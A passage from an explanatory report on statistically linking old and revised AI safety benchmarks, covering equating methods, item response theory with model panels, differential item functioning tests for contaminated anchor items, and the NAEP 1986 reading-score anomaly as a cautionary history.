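With 100 candidates or fewer, the best techniques were mostly joint calibration, using a version of the Rasch model that allows for partly correct answers, and odds-transform equating. The latter is a new method that matches the lowest, highest and average scores on the two forms with a single formula. With 500 or more candidates, item response models with varying discrimination did best if the groups differed in ability, and frequency estimation with kernel smoothing nearly always did best if they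 didn't. The margins were often tiny, and Benton and Carroll consider most of the techniques acceptable.

With 100 test takers per form and a medium difference in ability, even the best technique was off by about 2 points on average. For comparison, retraining added 2 or 3 percentage points in the opening example.

Choosing the wrong technique could lead to much larger errors than these figures suggest. Frequency estimation without smoothing had a median error of 0.5% with random groups of 2,000 and an 18% overlap. When the groups differed greatly in ability, its median error was 6.5%, compared with 8.1% for samples of 50. Larger samples helped little because most of the error was bias. Like Tucker equating in the example above, frequency estimation adjusted too little for the difference between the groups. Chained methods had the same problem to a lesser degree, and item response theory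 methods had much less of it.

Benton and Carroll also included identity equating, which treats the same percentage on both forms as equivalent. A developer who compares raw safety scores from two test sets is doing this. In each of the 60 scenarios, 38 other techniques had a lower average error. Benton and Carroll note that identity equating might do better if there were outside reasons to expect the forms to be equally difficult.

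Among methods that use the anchors' item parameters, joint calibration did better than separate calibration in every scenario for the Rasch model. For the more complex models, Stocking–Lord always did better than Haebara. The differences were again small. The more complex models also produced some very poor results with samples of 50 or 100, probably because the fitting procedure did not converge.

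These results are probably a best case for a before-and-after comparison. Each pair of forms came from a single exam that everyone took under the same conditions, so no anchor could leak or become easier between the "before" and "after" tests. The forms were also random divisions of that exam, whereas a revised benchmark may have quite different content.

Researchers have also used language models to link two test forms, in an experiment on the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They split about 220 questions from one form into two artificial forms with no questions in common. Three OpenAI models predicted how likely a typical examinee at each of five levels, from first-year medical student to first-year resident, was to answer each question correctly. Each pairing of model and level served as one imaginary test taker, giving 15 for each form, and the researchers averaged over 50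 repetitions. They estimated each imaginary test taker's ability separately on the two forms and applied mean-sigma linking to the abilities.

All the questions had already been put on one scale using real answers from about 1,500 examinees, so the correct slope was 1 and the correct intercept was 0. The estimated slope was never off by more than 0.03, but the intercept was less accurate. When the forms differed in average difficulty by 0.25, the intercept was off by as much as 0.11, nearly half of the difference it was supposed to correct, and its 95% range was up to 0.45 wide. This error matters because the intercept is used to tell an easier test from a safer model. The method might suit a developer who has lost both the old model and the old prompts' anchors, but only for measuring fairly large effects.

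In a simulation, unlike in either of these studies, the researcher makes up the responses as well as the forms. Simulations are good for measuring how quickly error shrinks with more data, or how badly a method does when one assumption fails by a chosen amount. But they can't show which assumptions real safety training breaks or by how much, since the researcher chooses those in advance.

### Using language models as the link

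Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, linked many sets of items through common models. They wanted to shorten benchmarks by choosing each item to suit the current estimate of the model's ability, which requires knowing every item's difficulty. Fitting thousands of items at once was too slow, so they split five benchmarks into subsets of at least 100 items and calibrated each subset separately. HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, was split into 50 subsets.

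Each subset then had its own scale. For each benchmark, between 3,467 and 4,680 models had answered every item, so Li and colleagues could use mean-sigma linking with the models' abilities in place of anchor difficulties. If the same models' abilities average 0 on one subset's scale and 0.1 on another's, and are twice as spread out on the first, the slope and intercept are the same as in the worked example.

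They also tested how well the difficulties carried over to other models, using ARC, a benchmark of science questions. In one experiment they calibrated the items without any of the 321 models in the Mixtral family. In another they calibrated them using only models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The short tests' estimates of full-benchmark accuracy were off by about 4.5 percentage points for both the Mixtral family and the later models, compared with about 3 points for a random selection of models.

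Li and colleagues also report errors in estimated ability, which at the strictest precision setting rose from 0.084 for randomly chosen models to 0.126 for later ones. These errors are weaker evidence about linking because each is the gap between a short test's estimate and a full-length test's estimate, and both use the same calibrated difficulties. If all the items had become easier for newer models, both estimates would have been too high and the gap might have stayed small.

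Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, used a much smaller panel of nine reference models and included safety. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, has a reusable anchor set for each of four behaviors, including refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Each reference model answered each item 40 times, and Wang and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the results. They then hold the item difficulties fixed, so a new model needs to answer only the anchor items to be placed on the scale. A developer could use such a set before and after an intervention without linking anything again.

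To see how much the scale depends on the panel, Wang and colleagues removed one model at a time and refitted the difficulties. The typical item moved by about 0.1 logits, but one item in twenty moved by at least 0.34 to 0.52 logits, depending on the behavior. The typical shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times what sampling error alone would produce if the Rasch model were right. The removed model's ability changed by at most 0.08 logits, because item errors mostly cancel out over 183 to 416 anchors, though they would cancel less well over 20.

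The method is less reliable for models outside the reference panel's ability range. On harmful requests, the nine reference models had abilities between −0.76 and 1.05. Wang and colleagues tested five models from other families, and three were above that range. The highest, Falcon-H1R-7B, had an estimated ability of 3.60 based on all the anchors. For such a model, the method's developers generate new items that it passes about half the time and calibrate them on the reference panel. Adding 47 of these items lowered Falcon's estimate to 3.28. The standard error was only 0.03, but it assumes the item difficulties are exactly right and so leaves out the linking error. Safety training could also push a model above the reference panel's range, which would make the size of its gain especially uncertain.

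### Epoch AI's common scale for benchmarks

The research organization Epoch AI links whole benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) treated each benchmark as a single item in the two-parameter formula, with a model's average score replacing its chance of passing and a "slope" replacing discrimination. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. Models tested on several benchmarks linked those benchmarks to one another. Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

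The method needs only published averages, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the results without adding any data, as Ho and colleagues point out. They also think the estimated difficulties of the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

A single number also doesn't show whether a model is better at some kinds of tasks than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. A link between those two benchmarks would therefore depend on which developers' models were tested on both. Safety benchmarks may have the same problem if they measure more than one trait.

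Ho and colleagues also used synthetic scores to test whether their method could detect a known doubling in the rate of AI progress. It usually detected the doubling within two or three months. But when they generated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. They attribute these false alarms to their detection procedure, which they call ad hoc, and recommend using it only to flag cases for further study.

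The current version is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version of the same formula that gives each model a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes give little information about where a model belongs. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no interval, and every other model's interval shows its position relative to them.

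A gain in points on one benchmark can't be carried over to another, even if the two are equally hard, because their slopes can differ. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 for both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model that improved from 140 to 150 on the index would be expected to go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Benchmarks can also change while keeping their names. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats each version as a separate item on a similar scale. A new version begins when more than half of the models listed in two successive snapshots have changed score and the median change is at least one percentage point. Models with scores from several periods link the versions. GPT-4o, for instance, has scores from between 2024 and 2026 on 17 items. Developers of safety benchmarks could easily adopt the same rule, though it would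 miss a revision that raised half the models' scores and left the rest unchanged.

### Small panels of related models

A developer who wants to link two versions of a safety benchmark will rarely have thousands of models that have taken both. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines two cases with very few. In one, seven AI systems had results on both versions of METR's Time Horizon, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete half the time. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of new scores against old was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Doubling a system's time horizon on the old version thus corresponded to multiplying it by about 2.3 on the new one, so the revision changed the size of the unit as well as the zero point.

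The other case involved six systems that had taken both MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the harder MMLU-Pro. In log-odds the slope was 0.98, which suggests a simple shift in difficulty, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 1.16. In raw percentages the slope was 1.31. Costa calculates that a bridge of this size can reliably detect a slope only if it differs from 1 by at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 systems. With about six common systems, a developer usually can't tell whether mean linking is enough or the slope needs correcting too.

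The number of models can be misleading, because many are closely related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but these covered only 50 combinations of model family and size. When it split the models at random into two halves, the item difficulties estimated from each half had a correlation of 0.992, so the estimates contain little random error for models of this kind. But both halves contained the same families, so we can't tell from this whether the difficulties would be the same for a new family.

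Models from the same family add less information than unrelated models, because the same items tend to be unexpectedly easy or hard for all of them. Suppose a panel has 100 models in ten families of ten, and these deviations from an item's expected difficulty have a correlation of 0.5 within a family. The panel then estimates the item's difficulty across families only about as precisely as 18 unrelated models would.

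Even a large and varied panel leaves some uncertainty about the model the developer cares about. The previous section used common models whose log-odds of a safe response averaged 0.54 higher on B than on A, which left an estimated effect of 0.13. Suppose there were five of them, with differences of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and ignore the noise in each figure. Their standard deviation is 0.18. If the old model is like a random draw from the same population, the standard error of its predicted difference is 0.18 × √(1 + 1/5), or 0.20, which is larger than the effect. Adding common models would make the average more precise, but the standard error would never fall below 0.18, because B is easier than A by different amounts for different models.

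A developer can check this directly by treating one of the common models as if it had been retrained. In the example, leaving out the model with a difference of 0.8 and linking the sets with the other four gives an average difference of 0.475. The omitted model would then appear to have gained about 0.3 logits, although it hasn't changed. Repeating this for each common model gives a realistic idea of how large a false gain can be. This check can't detect anchors that the intervention itself has made easier, because none of these models has undergone the intervention.

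## How to find items whose difficulty changes with the intervention

To find anchors that an intervention has made easier, an analyst has to compare models that have undergone it (treated models) with untreated models of the same ability. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) only if treated and untreated models of the same ability have different chances of passing it. Comparing pass rates without matching on ability is not enough, because an intervention that makes models safer in general will raise the pass rate on almost every item.

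Suppose models fall into a low-ability band and a high-ability band. On one item, 40% of models in the low band pass and 70% in the high band, whether or not they are treated. If 80% of treated models are in the high band but only 20% of untreated ones are, then 64% of treated models pass the item and 46% of untreated ones do. This 18-point gap comes entirely from a difference in ability, which psychometricians call impact, and not from DIF.

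Total scores can't show whether a gap between groups reflects a real difference in ability or questions that work differently for each group. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for researchers in biology education, describes a 20-question test on which 246 men averaged 12.70 and 405 women averaged 11.92. Three kinds of test for differential item functioning (DIF) flagged no questions, so the tutorial attributes the gap to a real difference in understanding, though with groups of this size the tests could miss modest DIF. The tutorial also simulates 1,000 men and 1,000 women who have exactly the same distribution of total scores, even though two of the 20 questions work differently for men and women.

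In the two-parameter model, an untreated model's log-odds of passing an item are a(θ − b). Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, describe DIF with two extra terms, which here apply only to treated models:

log-odds = a(θ − b) + δ + γθ

If γ is zero and δ is not, the DIF is uniform, meaning that treatment changes the log-odds by the same amount at every ability. If γ is not zero, the DIF is non-uniform, and the size of the change depends on ability. Treatment can then make an item easier for weak models and harder for strong ones. Uniform DIF still changes pass rates by different amounts at different abilities. A δ of 0.8 raises a 50% chance of passing to 69%, but a 95% chance to only 98%.

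### Testing one item

The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts test takers into bands by total score and compares the odds of passing within each band. Suppose 400 models have taken an item:

| Ability band | Treated: pass | Treated: fail | Untreated: pass | Untreated: fail | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 2.25 |
| High | 84 | 16 | 70 | 30 | 2.25 |

In the low band, the treated models' odds of passing are 60/40, or 1.5, and the untreated models' odds are 40/60, or 0.67. The ratio is 2.25. In the high band the odds are 5.25 and 2.33, and the ratio is again 2.25. To combine the bands, the analyst multiplies treated passes by untreated fails in each band, divides by the number of models in the band, and adds up the results. The same sum for treated fails and untreated passes goes underneath:

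(60 × 60/200 + 84 × 30/200) / (40 × 40/200 + 16 × 70/200) = 30.6/13.6 = 2.25

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts the odds ratio to the delta scale by taking its natural logarithm and multiplying by 2.35. Here the delta is 2.35 × 0.81, or about 1.9. It is positive because the item is easier for treated models. ETS puts items in three categories (Zieky, 2003, *A DIF Primer*). Category A items have a delta that is below 1 in size or not significantly different from zero. Category C items have large DIF, meaning a delta that is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1. All other items are in category B.

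*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates the cut-offs into pass rates. If one group has a 50% chance of passing, a delta of 1 in its favor means the other group has about a 39% chance, and a delta of 1.5 means about 35%. In logits, the cut-offs are roughly 0.43 and 0.64.

In the example, the delta of 1.9 has a standard error of about 0.52. A one-sided test at the 5% level finds it significantly greater than 1 (p = 0.04), so the item goes in category C. With half as many models and the same pass rates, it would drop to category B. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) concluded that the classification rule often misses DIF even in large samples. For example, an item whose true delta is exactly 1.5 will have an estimate above 1.5 only about half the time,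 however many test takers there are.

The Mantel–Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose we leave the low band as it is but swap the two groups in the high band, so that 70 treated models and 84 untreated models pass. The odds ratio is 2.25 in the low band and 0.44 in the high one. The combined ratio is 1.15, for a delta of 0.3, which counts as negligible.

Logistic regression handles this case better. It predicts the log-odds of passing from ability, treatment, and the product of the two:

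log-odds = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

G is 1 for treated models and 0 for untreated models. If β₃ is zero, β₂ measures uniform DIF, while a nonzero β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF. With the low band coded as θ = 0 and the high band as θ = 1, the original table gives β₂ = 0.81 and β₃ = 0. The swapped version gives the same β₂ but a β₃ of −1.62, so the treated models have an advantage of 0.81 logits in the low band and a disadvantage of 0.81 logits in the high band.

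Effect sizes for logistic regression are less settled. One common measure is the increase in Nagelkerke's R², a statistic for how well a regression fits, when the analyst adds the treatment terms. Cichrová and colleagues list two sets of cut-offs for it. One treats any increase below 0.13 as negligible and the other treats any increase of at least 0.07 as large, so an increase of 0.10 is negligible under the first set and large under the second. In their simulations, several common measures gave inconsistent classifications, and they propose revised cut-offs. Reporting the difference in log-odds itself avoids most of the confusion.

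An IRT comparison estimates the item's difficulty and discrimination separately for treated and untreated models, on a common scale, and tests whether the estimates differ. The extra work is worthwhile when discrimination varies a lot between items, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found it does on safety benchmarks. Wallin and Huang point out that a total score contains all the information about ability in the Rasch model but not in the two-parameter model. When discrimination varies, two tested models can have the same total but different likely abilities, so matching on totals can make items appear to have DIF when they don't.

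The disadvantage is that this method needs a large sample. *Checking Equity* cites a recommendation of 500 test takers per group for an IRT model that includes guessing. With 246 men, the tutorial's analysis had to leave out one very hard question because its standard errors were too large.

Any test applied to every item will flag some by mistake. If 200 items have not changed in difficulty, a test at the 5% significance level will flag about 10 of them by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of those flags may be errors. *Checking Equity* recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false flags among all flags.

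### Which items can serve as anchors

All of these tests compare models of equal ability, but the analyst can estimate ability only from the items being tested. If some items have DIF, the ability estimates are wrong, and the analyst needs good ability estimates to tell which items have DIF.

Wallin and Huang illustrate the problem with five Rasch items. Three work the same way in both groups, and the other two are easier for one group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the item with the 0.8-logit difference has no DIF and uses it as the only anchor, that group's average ability appears 0.8 logits higher than it is. The anchor then seems to have no DIF, while the first three items seem 0.8 logits harder for that group. As with two unlinked test sets, the correct and mistaken accounts predict exactly the same responses.

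Using several anchors reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose three anchors link an old model to a retrained one whose general ability hasn't changed, but the new training data included something very close to one anchor, which made that anchor 0.9 logits easier. A mean link averages the three changes (0, 0 and 0.9), so it overestimates the retrained model's ability by 0.3 logits. That makes a true pass rate of 75% look like 80%. With 20 anchors, the same fault would add only 0.045 logits, but a training set that covers one anchor may well cover others.

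The median of the three changes is 0, the correct answer here. Purification also works. It starts with all the items, flags those with apparent DIF, drops them from the ability estimate, and tests every item again. In the example, the anchors deviate from the average gain by −0.3, −0.3 and +0.6. The third deviates most, and dropping it brings the estimated gain to 0. Zieky describes a single round of purification at ETS, while other versions repeat it until the set of anchors stops changing.

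Now suppose the training data affected two of the three anchors. The changes are 0, 0.9 and 0.9, and their mean is 0.6. The unaffected anchor deviates most from the mean, at −0.6, so purification drops it. The remaining two anchors agree, so the procedure stops with an estimated gain of 0.9, which is further from the true gain of 0 than the simple mean is. The median is also 0.9.

Purification does not always help, even when most items are sound. Zwick found that it improves detection when DIF runs mainly in one direction but can reduce it when the DIF favoring each group is about equal. *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, which simulated 40 conditions, likewise found that the unpurified method generally did better when DIF was balanced. This is probably because balanced effects cancel in the total score, which makes it a fair measure of ability already,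 so dropping items only shortens the test. Zwick advises purifying when nothing is known about the pattern. The case for purifying is stronger for safety training, which aims to push responses in one direction.

Several newer methods avoid testing items one by one:

- Regularized methods such as the lasso estimate all the item effects together, with a penalty on their size that shrinks small effects to exactly zero. The items left at zero act as the anchors.
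- Robust methods treat items with DIF as outliers and limit their influence on the link between the two scales.
- Minimum-L1 methods choose the change in ability that makes the total size of the item effects, ignoring signs, as small as possible. In the Rasch model, this comes to taking the median.

Neither purification nor the lasso guarantees valid p-values. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* that purification uses the same responses to choose the anchors and then to test the remaining items, so its p-values don't account for the chance that it chose the wrong anchors. Their own method uses the minimum-L1 condition and gives valid p-values and confidence intervals without known anchors, provided that a large enough proportion of the items have no DIF.

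That condition may be hard to meet with language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' results on the same math problems in English and ten other languages, and found significant DIF in 34% to 63% of the items, depending on the language. Changing the language is not a safety intervention, but the result makes it unwise to assume that only a few items will change in difficulty.

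If most items move together, the disagreement is partly about what "ability" means. Suppose retraining makes 120 of 200 prompts easier by 0.8 logits and has no effect on the other 80. Under the median rule, ability rises by 0.8 and the 80 prompts are treated as having become harder. Under the mean rule, ability rises by 0.48. If the 80 prompts are used as anchors, ability doesn't change and the other 120 show DIF. All three descriptions fit the responses equally well, and in each the first set gains 0.8 logits relative to the second. A developer would do better to report the gain on each set than a single overall gain.

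### How item effects add up

At a given level of ability, DIF changes the expected total score by the sum of its effects on the items. The effect on each item is the treated models' chance of passing it minus the untreated models' chance. Effects in opposite directions cancel, as most did in the earlier example of a model that started passing twelve weapons prompts and stopped passing ten others.

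Small effects can also add up without any single item standing out. If 60 prompts in a set of 100 each become 3 points easier, the score rises by 1.8 points, about as much as retraining added on set B in the opening example. For a prompt with a pass rate near 50%, a change of 3 points is 0.12 logits, or 0.3 on the delta scale. ETS would put all 60 in category A. A median rule would count the whole 0.12 as a gain in ability, since more than half the items share it.

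Evaluators who check items for DIF therefore still need to calculate its effect on the total score. If the DIF is non-uniform, this effect depends on the models' abilities. For example, the item with the swapped high band raises a weak model's expected score by 0.20 and lowers a strong model's by 0.14.

### What a flag can mean

A flag shows that an item behaved differently for matched groups, but not why. Zieky gives the example of a math test with many algebra questions and few geometry questions. Matching people on the total score mostly matches them on algebra, so a good geometry question may show DIF because the groups differ in geometry skill. A safety benchmark made up mainly of prompts about violence could produce the same effect in its few prompts about privacy.

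Sometimes the difference is part of what the test should measure. Women taking a nursing licensing exam may find a question about breast cancer easier than men of equal overall ability. Zieky considers the question fair if every nurse ought to know the answer, but possibly unfair in a test of general knowledge. Similarly, if safety training concentrated on weapons and treated models do unusually well on weapons prompts, those prompts may be flagged simply because the training worked on them.

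If the weapons prompts gained 0.9 logits more than the rest of the test, the model may have learned something general about weapons requests, or it may equally have memorized those prompts. The DIF statistic would be the same in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence, such as results on new weapons prompts that could not have been in the training data. If the new prompts show the same extra gain, the model probably learned something general. If they show no extra gain, the original prompts had probably leaked into the training data, or the model had learned to recognize their wording.

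Even if the extra gain is real, weapons prompts are poor anchors for a test about other subjects, because using them would overstate the model's general improvement. The developer can keep them in the safety score but leave them out of the link. Deleting them altogether would make the groups look more alike but would also remove weapons from the test.

Reading the items can help explain why a statistical test flagged them, but it is much less reliable for predicting which ones will be flagged. *Checking Equity* describes a 78-question science test for fifth graders. Experts picked out one question as possibly biased, but the statistics did not flag it. The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged nine others. The tutorial also reports a case closer to a before-and-after comparison, in which researchers looked for changes over time in a questionnaire on students' interest in health science. Most items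 asked what students thought of the science they were already doing, while the three flagged items asked whether they wanted to spend more time on it. That difference suggested an explanation once the statistics had identified the items.

### When there is only one retrained model

The worked example used 200 treated models and 200 untreated ones, but a developer usually has one of each. A single pass or fail from each model on an item gives almost no information about DIF, so the developer needs more results.

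The easiest way to find these items is to run each prompt many times on both models. If the developer runs a prompt 100 times on each model and both pass about half the time, the change in log-odds has a standard error of about 0.28. That is small enough to detect an item that moved by 0.64 logits more than the average, which is roughly the ETS cut-off for large DIF. At a pass rate near 95%, the standard error is about 0.65, so the same shift couldn't be distinguished from sampling noise. Repeated sampling makes the estimates for these two models more precise, but it doesn't show whether the intervention would affect the same items again.

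Retraining from several random seeds shows how much of an item's change depends on chance in the training run. But every run starts from the same base model and usually uses the same data. If the data contains an anchor item, that item will probably become easier for all the retrained models, and this consistency will make the spurious gain look more trustworthy.

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, show when an item's difficulty changed. A prompt that suddenly becomes easy just after the model is trained on a particular batch of data is a good candidate for leakage. Successive checkpoints are nearly the same model, so ten of them count as far fewer than ten independent test takers.

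Applying the intervention to several base models is the most informative option and the most expensive. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a range of models on harmless data in different languages, then measured how often they complied with harmful requests, averaging over three seeds. For Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small model from Google, compliance rose drastically after training in every language except Irish, often doubling. Other base models gave different results, which more seeds for Gemma alone would not have revealed. A claim about a whole type of intervention requires varying other settings too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists the training data's subject and size, the learning rate, the system prompt and the sampling temperature among those still to be explored.

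Suppose a developer treats five base models, using four seeds for each and saving five checkpoints from every run, for a total of 100 treated models. If an item's unexpected gains have a correlation of 0.8 among models with the same base, the 100 models contain about as much information as 6 independent ones. An ordinary Mantel–Haenszel test would count them as 100 independent models, so its standard error would be about four times too small.

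A safer analysis uses one number per base model. For each base, the developer calculates how much more the item gained than the average item, averages this over seeds and checkpoints, and tests whether the average of the five results differs from zero. This also accounts for each treated model being descended from an untreated one. If the five results have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, their average must reach about 0.62 logits to be significant at the 5% level. With five base models, the developer can therefore detect large DIF in a single item, but little else.

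With only one base model, testing groups of items is more realistic. Suppose retraining raises the pass rate from 60% to 80% on 100 weapons prompts, and from 75% to 77% on 300 other prompts. If we treat the prompts within each group as equally hard, the gains are 0.98 and 0.11 logits. The difference of 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.37, even if we ignore that both models answered the same prompts. The developer should choose the groups before looking at the results, because almost any test will contain some cluster of prompts that improved by chance.

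### Diagnosing a suspected false gain

The checks below are for cases where a retrained model scores higher on a new test set than the old model did on an old one. They are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Grading comes first because the effects of a change of grader can look like those of almost every other problem.

1. Score the saved responses from both runs with the same grader, and read a sample of them. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) noted slight differences in response format between fine-tuned models that could have made its measures underestimate their performance on tasks.
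2. Run the old model on the new set, with the same settings as the retrained model. If its score is about as high, the new set is easier and there is little gain left to explain.
3. If the old model is no longer available, calculate the link again with each anchor left out in turn, and once more with the median in place of the mean. In the example with one contaminated anchor, leaving out a sound anchor gives a gain of 0.45, and leaving out the contaminated one gives 0.
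4. On the prompts that both models have taken, compare the gains by topic, by source and by whether the prompt was public before training. A gain confined to old public prompts points to leakage.
5. Write new prompts on the topics that gained most, and test both models on them. If the old model is gone, a set of untreated models can show how hard the new prompts are.
6. Test the retrained model on harmless requests as well, to check that it hasn't simply started refusing everything.
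7. Repeat the intervention with other seeds and base models if the claim is about the method and not just about this one model.

In some cases, the estimated gain will still depend on which items the analyst trusts as anchors. Wallin and Huang recommend reporting how the estimates differ instead of choosing whichever statistical model fits best. If one defensible set of anchors gives a gain of 0.05 logits and another gives 0.35, the developer should publish both figures and say which prompts account for the difference.

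## Tests that were changed or copied, and what happened to the scores

The best-known false change in test scores comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of American students since 1969. In 1986 it tested the reading of 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds, as it had in 1984. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) reports that the 17-year-olds' average fell so far in two years that nobody found the drop credible. The 9-year-olds' average fell by less, and the 13-year-olds' rose slightly.

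The two groups of 17-year-olds were born only two years apart, so most of them must have had much the same schooling. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that NAEP staff asked test publishers and state officials whether scores on other reading tests had also fallen, and found that they had not. NAEP's results in other subjects looked normal too. The staff considered many explanations, including the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* on a day of testing, and at first found none that explained the drop.

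Since 1984, questions had moved to different places in the test booklets and appeared next to different questions. According to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, students also took the test 22 days earlier and answered more questions about their backgrounds.

Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the changes in procedure or estimate their effect from the data they had. The two tests shared questions, but these were little help if they had become harder in their new context.

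A panel appointed by the Education Department and chaired by Haertel also blamed the changes in design and administration. It noticed that the gap between weak and strong readers was much wider in 1986, and suggested that the new procedures had mainly hurt the weaker ones. It also thought the 1984 average for 17-year-olds might have been too high, because tougher graduation rules could have pushed weak students out of school before they were tested. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and pointing to changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics in the early grades. Haertel replied that curricula don't change that fast, which is a good argument against a steep two-year fall but not against a small one.

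### How bridge samples separated the test from the students

To settle the question, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test in 1988. A bridge sample is a group of students tested under old procedures so that their results can be compared with those from a new version. If the students taking each version are random samples of the same population, any difference between their averages beyond sampling error must come from the test.

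Suppose, with invented numbers, that students averaged 290 on the old version in 1984 and 278 on the new version in 1986. In 1988, one random group averages 289 on the old version and another averages 280 on the new one, so the new version lowers scores by 9 points. Adding 9 to the 1986 average gives 287. Of the 12-point drop between 1984 and 1986, 9 points therefore came from the change of test and 3 from a decline in the students' reading. This works only if the new version lowered scores by as much in 1986 as it did in 1988.

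*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reported the results. According to Rothman's summary in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), reading performance declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The correction therefore shrank the large drops and turned the 13-year-olds' slight rise into a slight decline. Chall was right that some of the decline was real, though apparently not much of it.

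The scores probably fell because students saw the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. But the report said the results were "not fully understood," and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its trend. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, attributed the drop only "in part" to changes in the order and context of the questions. Haertel wrote in 2016 that the reasons might never be fully understood. The bridge samples could measure the total effect of the new version much better than the effect of each change.

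The investigators ended with a rule: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) credits the wording to Beaton and calls it a guiding rule for NAEP. The 1990 report also recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

NAEP's *Context Effects* explains that NAEP responded by keeping questions in fixed blocks and treating a question's estimated difficulty as valid only in the booklet arrangement that produced it. When NAEP has equivalent random samples, it prefers to link tests through those samples rather than through shared questions, because shared questions work as a link only if their surroundings don't affect their difficulty. For a language model, those surroundings include the system prompt and any worked examples before the question. A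 developer who changes either has probably changed the difficulty of every question, including the shared ones.

### The test that NAEP kept the same

NAEP also keeps a separate test, the long-term trend assessment, that changes as little as possible. Haertel dates the split to 1984 for reading and 1986 for mathematics, while Kolen places it after the 1986 results. For years the trend test kept NAEP's original procedures, including playing a tape recording of the questions to set the pace. The main test changed so much in the early 1990s that it needed new scales.

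In 2004 NAEP changed the trend test too. It had to provide accommodations for students with disabilities, and it also dropped the tape and removed "I don't know" from the answer choices. It ran the old and new versions side by side that year. NAEP had already decided to stop measuring trends in science, but it left science questions in the old booklets so that the reading and mathematics questions would appear alongside the same material as before. Scores on the two versions differed by only a few points, and NAEP reported both on the existing scale.

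The trend test is still in use. Chalkbeat's *New NAEP scores offer optimism for younger students* (2026) reports that between 2012 and 2025 the average score for 13-year-olds fell by 7 points in reading and 15 in mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 500. Unlike the 1986 drop, these declines can't be explained by a redesign as large as the one in the 1980s.

But keeping a test unchanged also has drawbacks. The trend test still follows reading objectives from 1979–80 and mathematics objectives from 1981–82, and NAEP ended the science trend largely because the content was badly out of date. Shepard (2022), in *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations*, argues that a test can fail to detect real progress if it doesn't keep up with what schools teach. Shepard recommends small, frequent revisions, which protect comparisons between neighboring years but somewhat weaken comparisons across decades.

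When the content does change, the National Academies list three options:

- If the old and new tests measure much the same thing, continue the trend.
- If they measure different but fairly closely related things, report two trends for a few rounds and then retire the old one.
- If the new test measures something too different, start a new trend.

Developers could do the same with a revised safety benchmark by running both the old and new versions for a few model releases. This would cost far less than testing two national samples of students.

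The difficulty of a single question can also drift in an unchanged test, as it did for NAEP's acid-rain question when the subject was in the news. Students in 1988 may well have known more about acid rain than students in 1978, but the gain on that question isn't evidence that they were better at science in general.

Kolen points out that questions can also get harder for students as their content becomes outdated. NAEP checks for changes in both directions and excludes questions whose estimated difficulty has changed a lot. In 1994, for example, it treated 3 of the 195 reading questions in the trend test as new ones. This keeps odd questions from distorting the trend, but it can also remove real progress from it if schools have started teaching a topic better.

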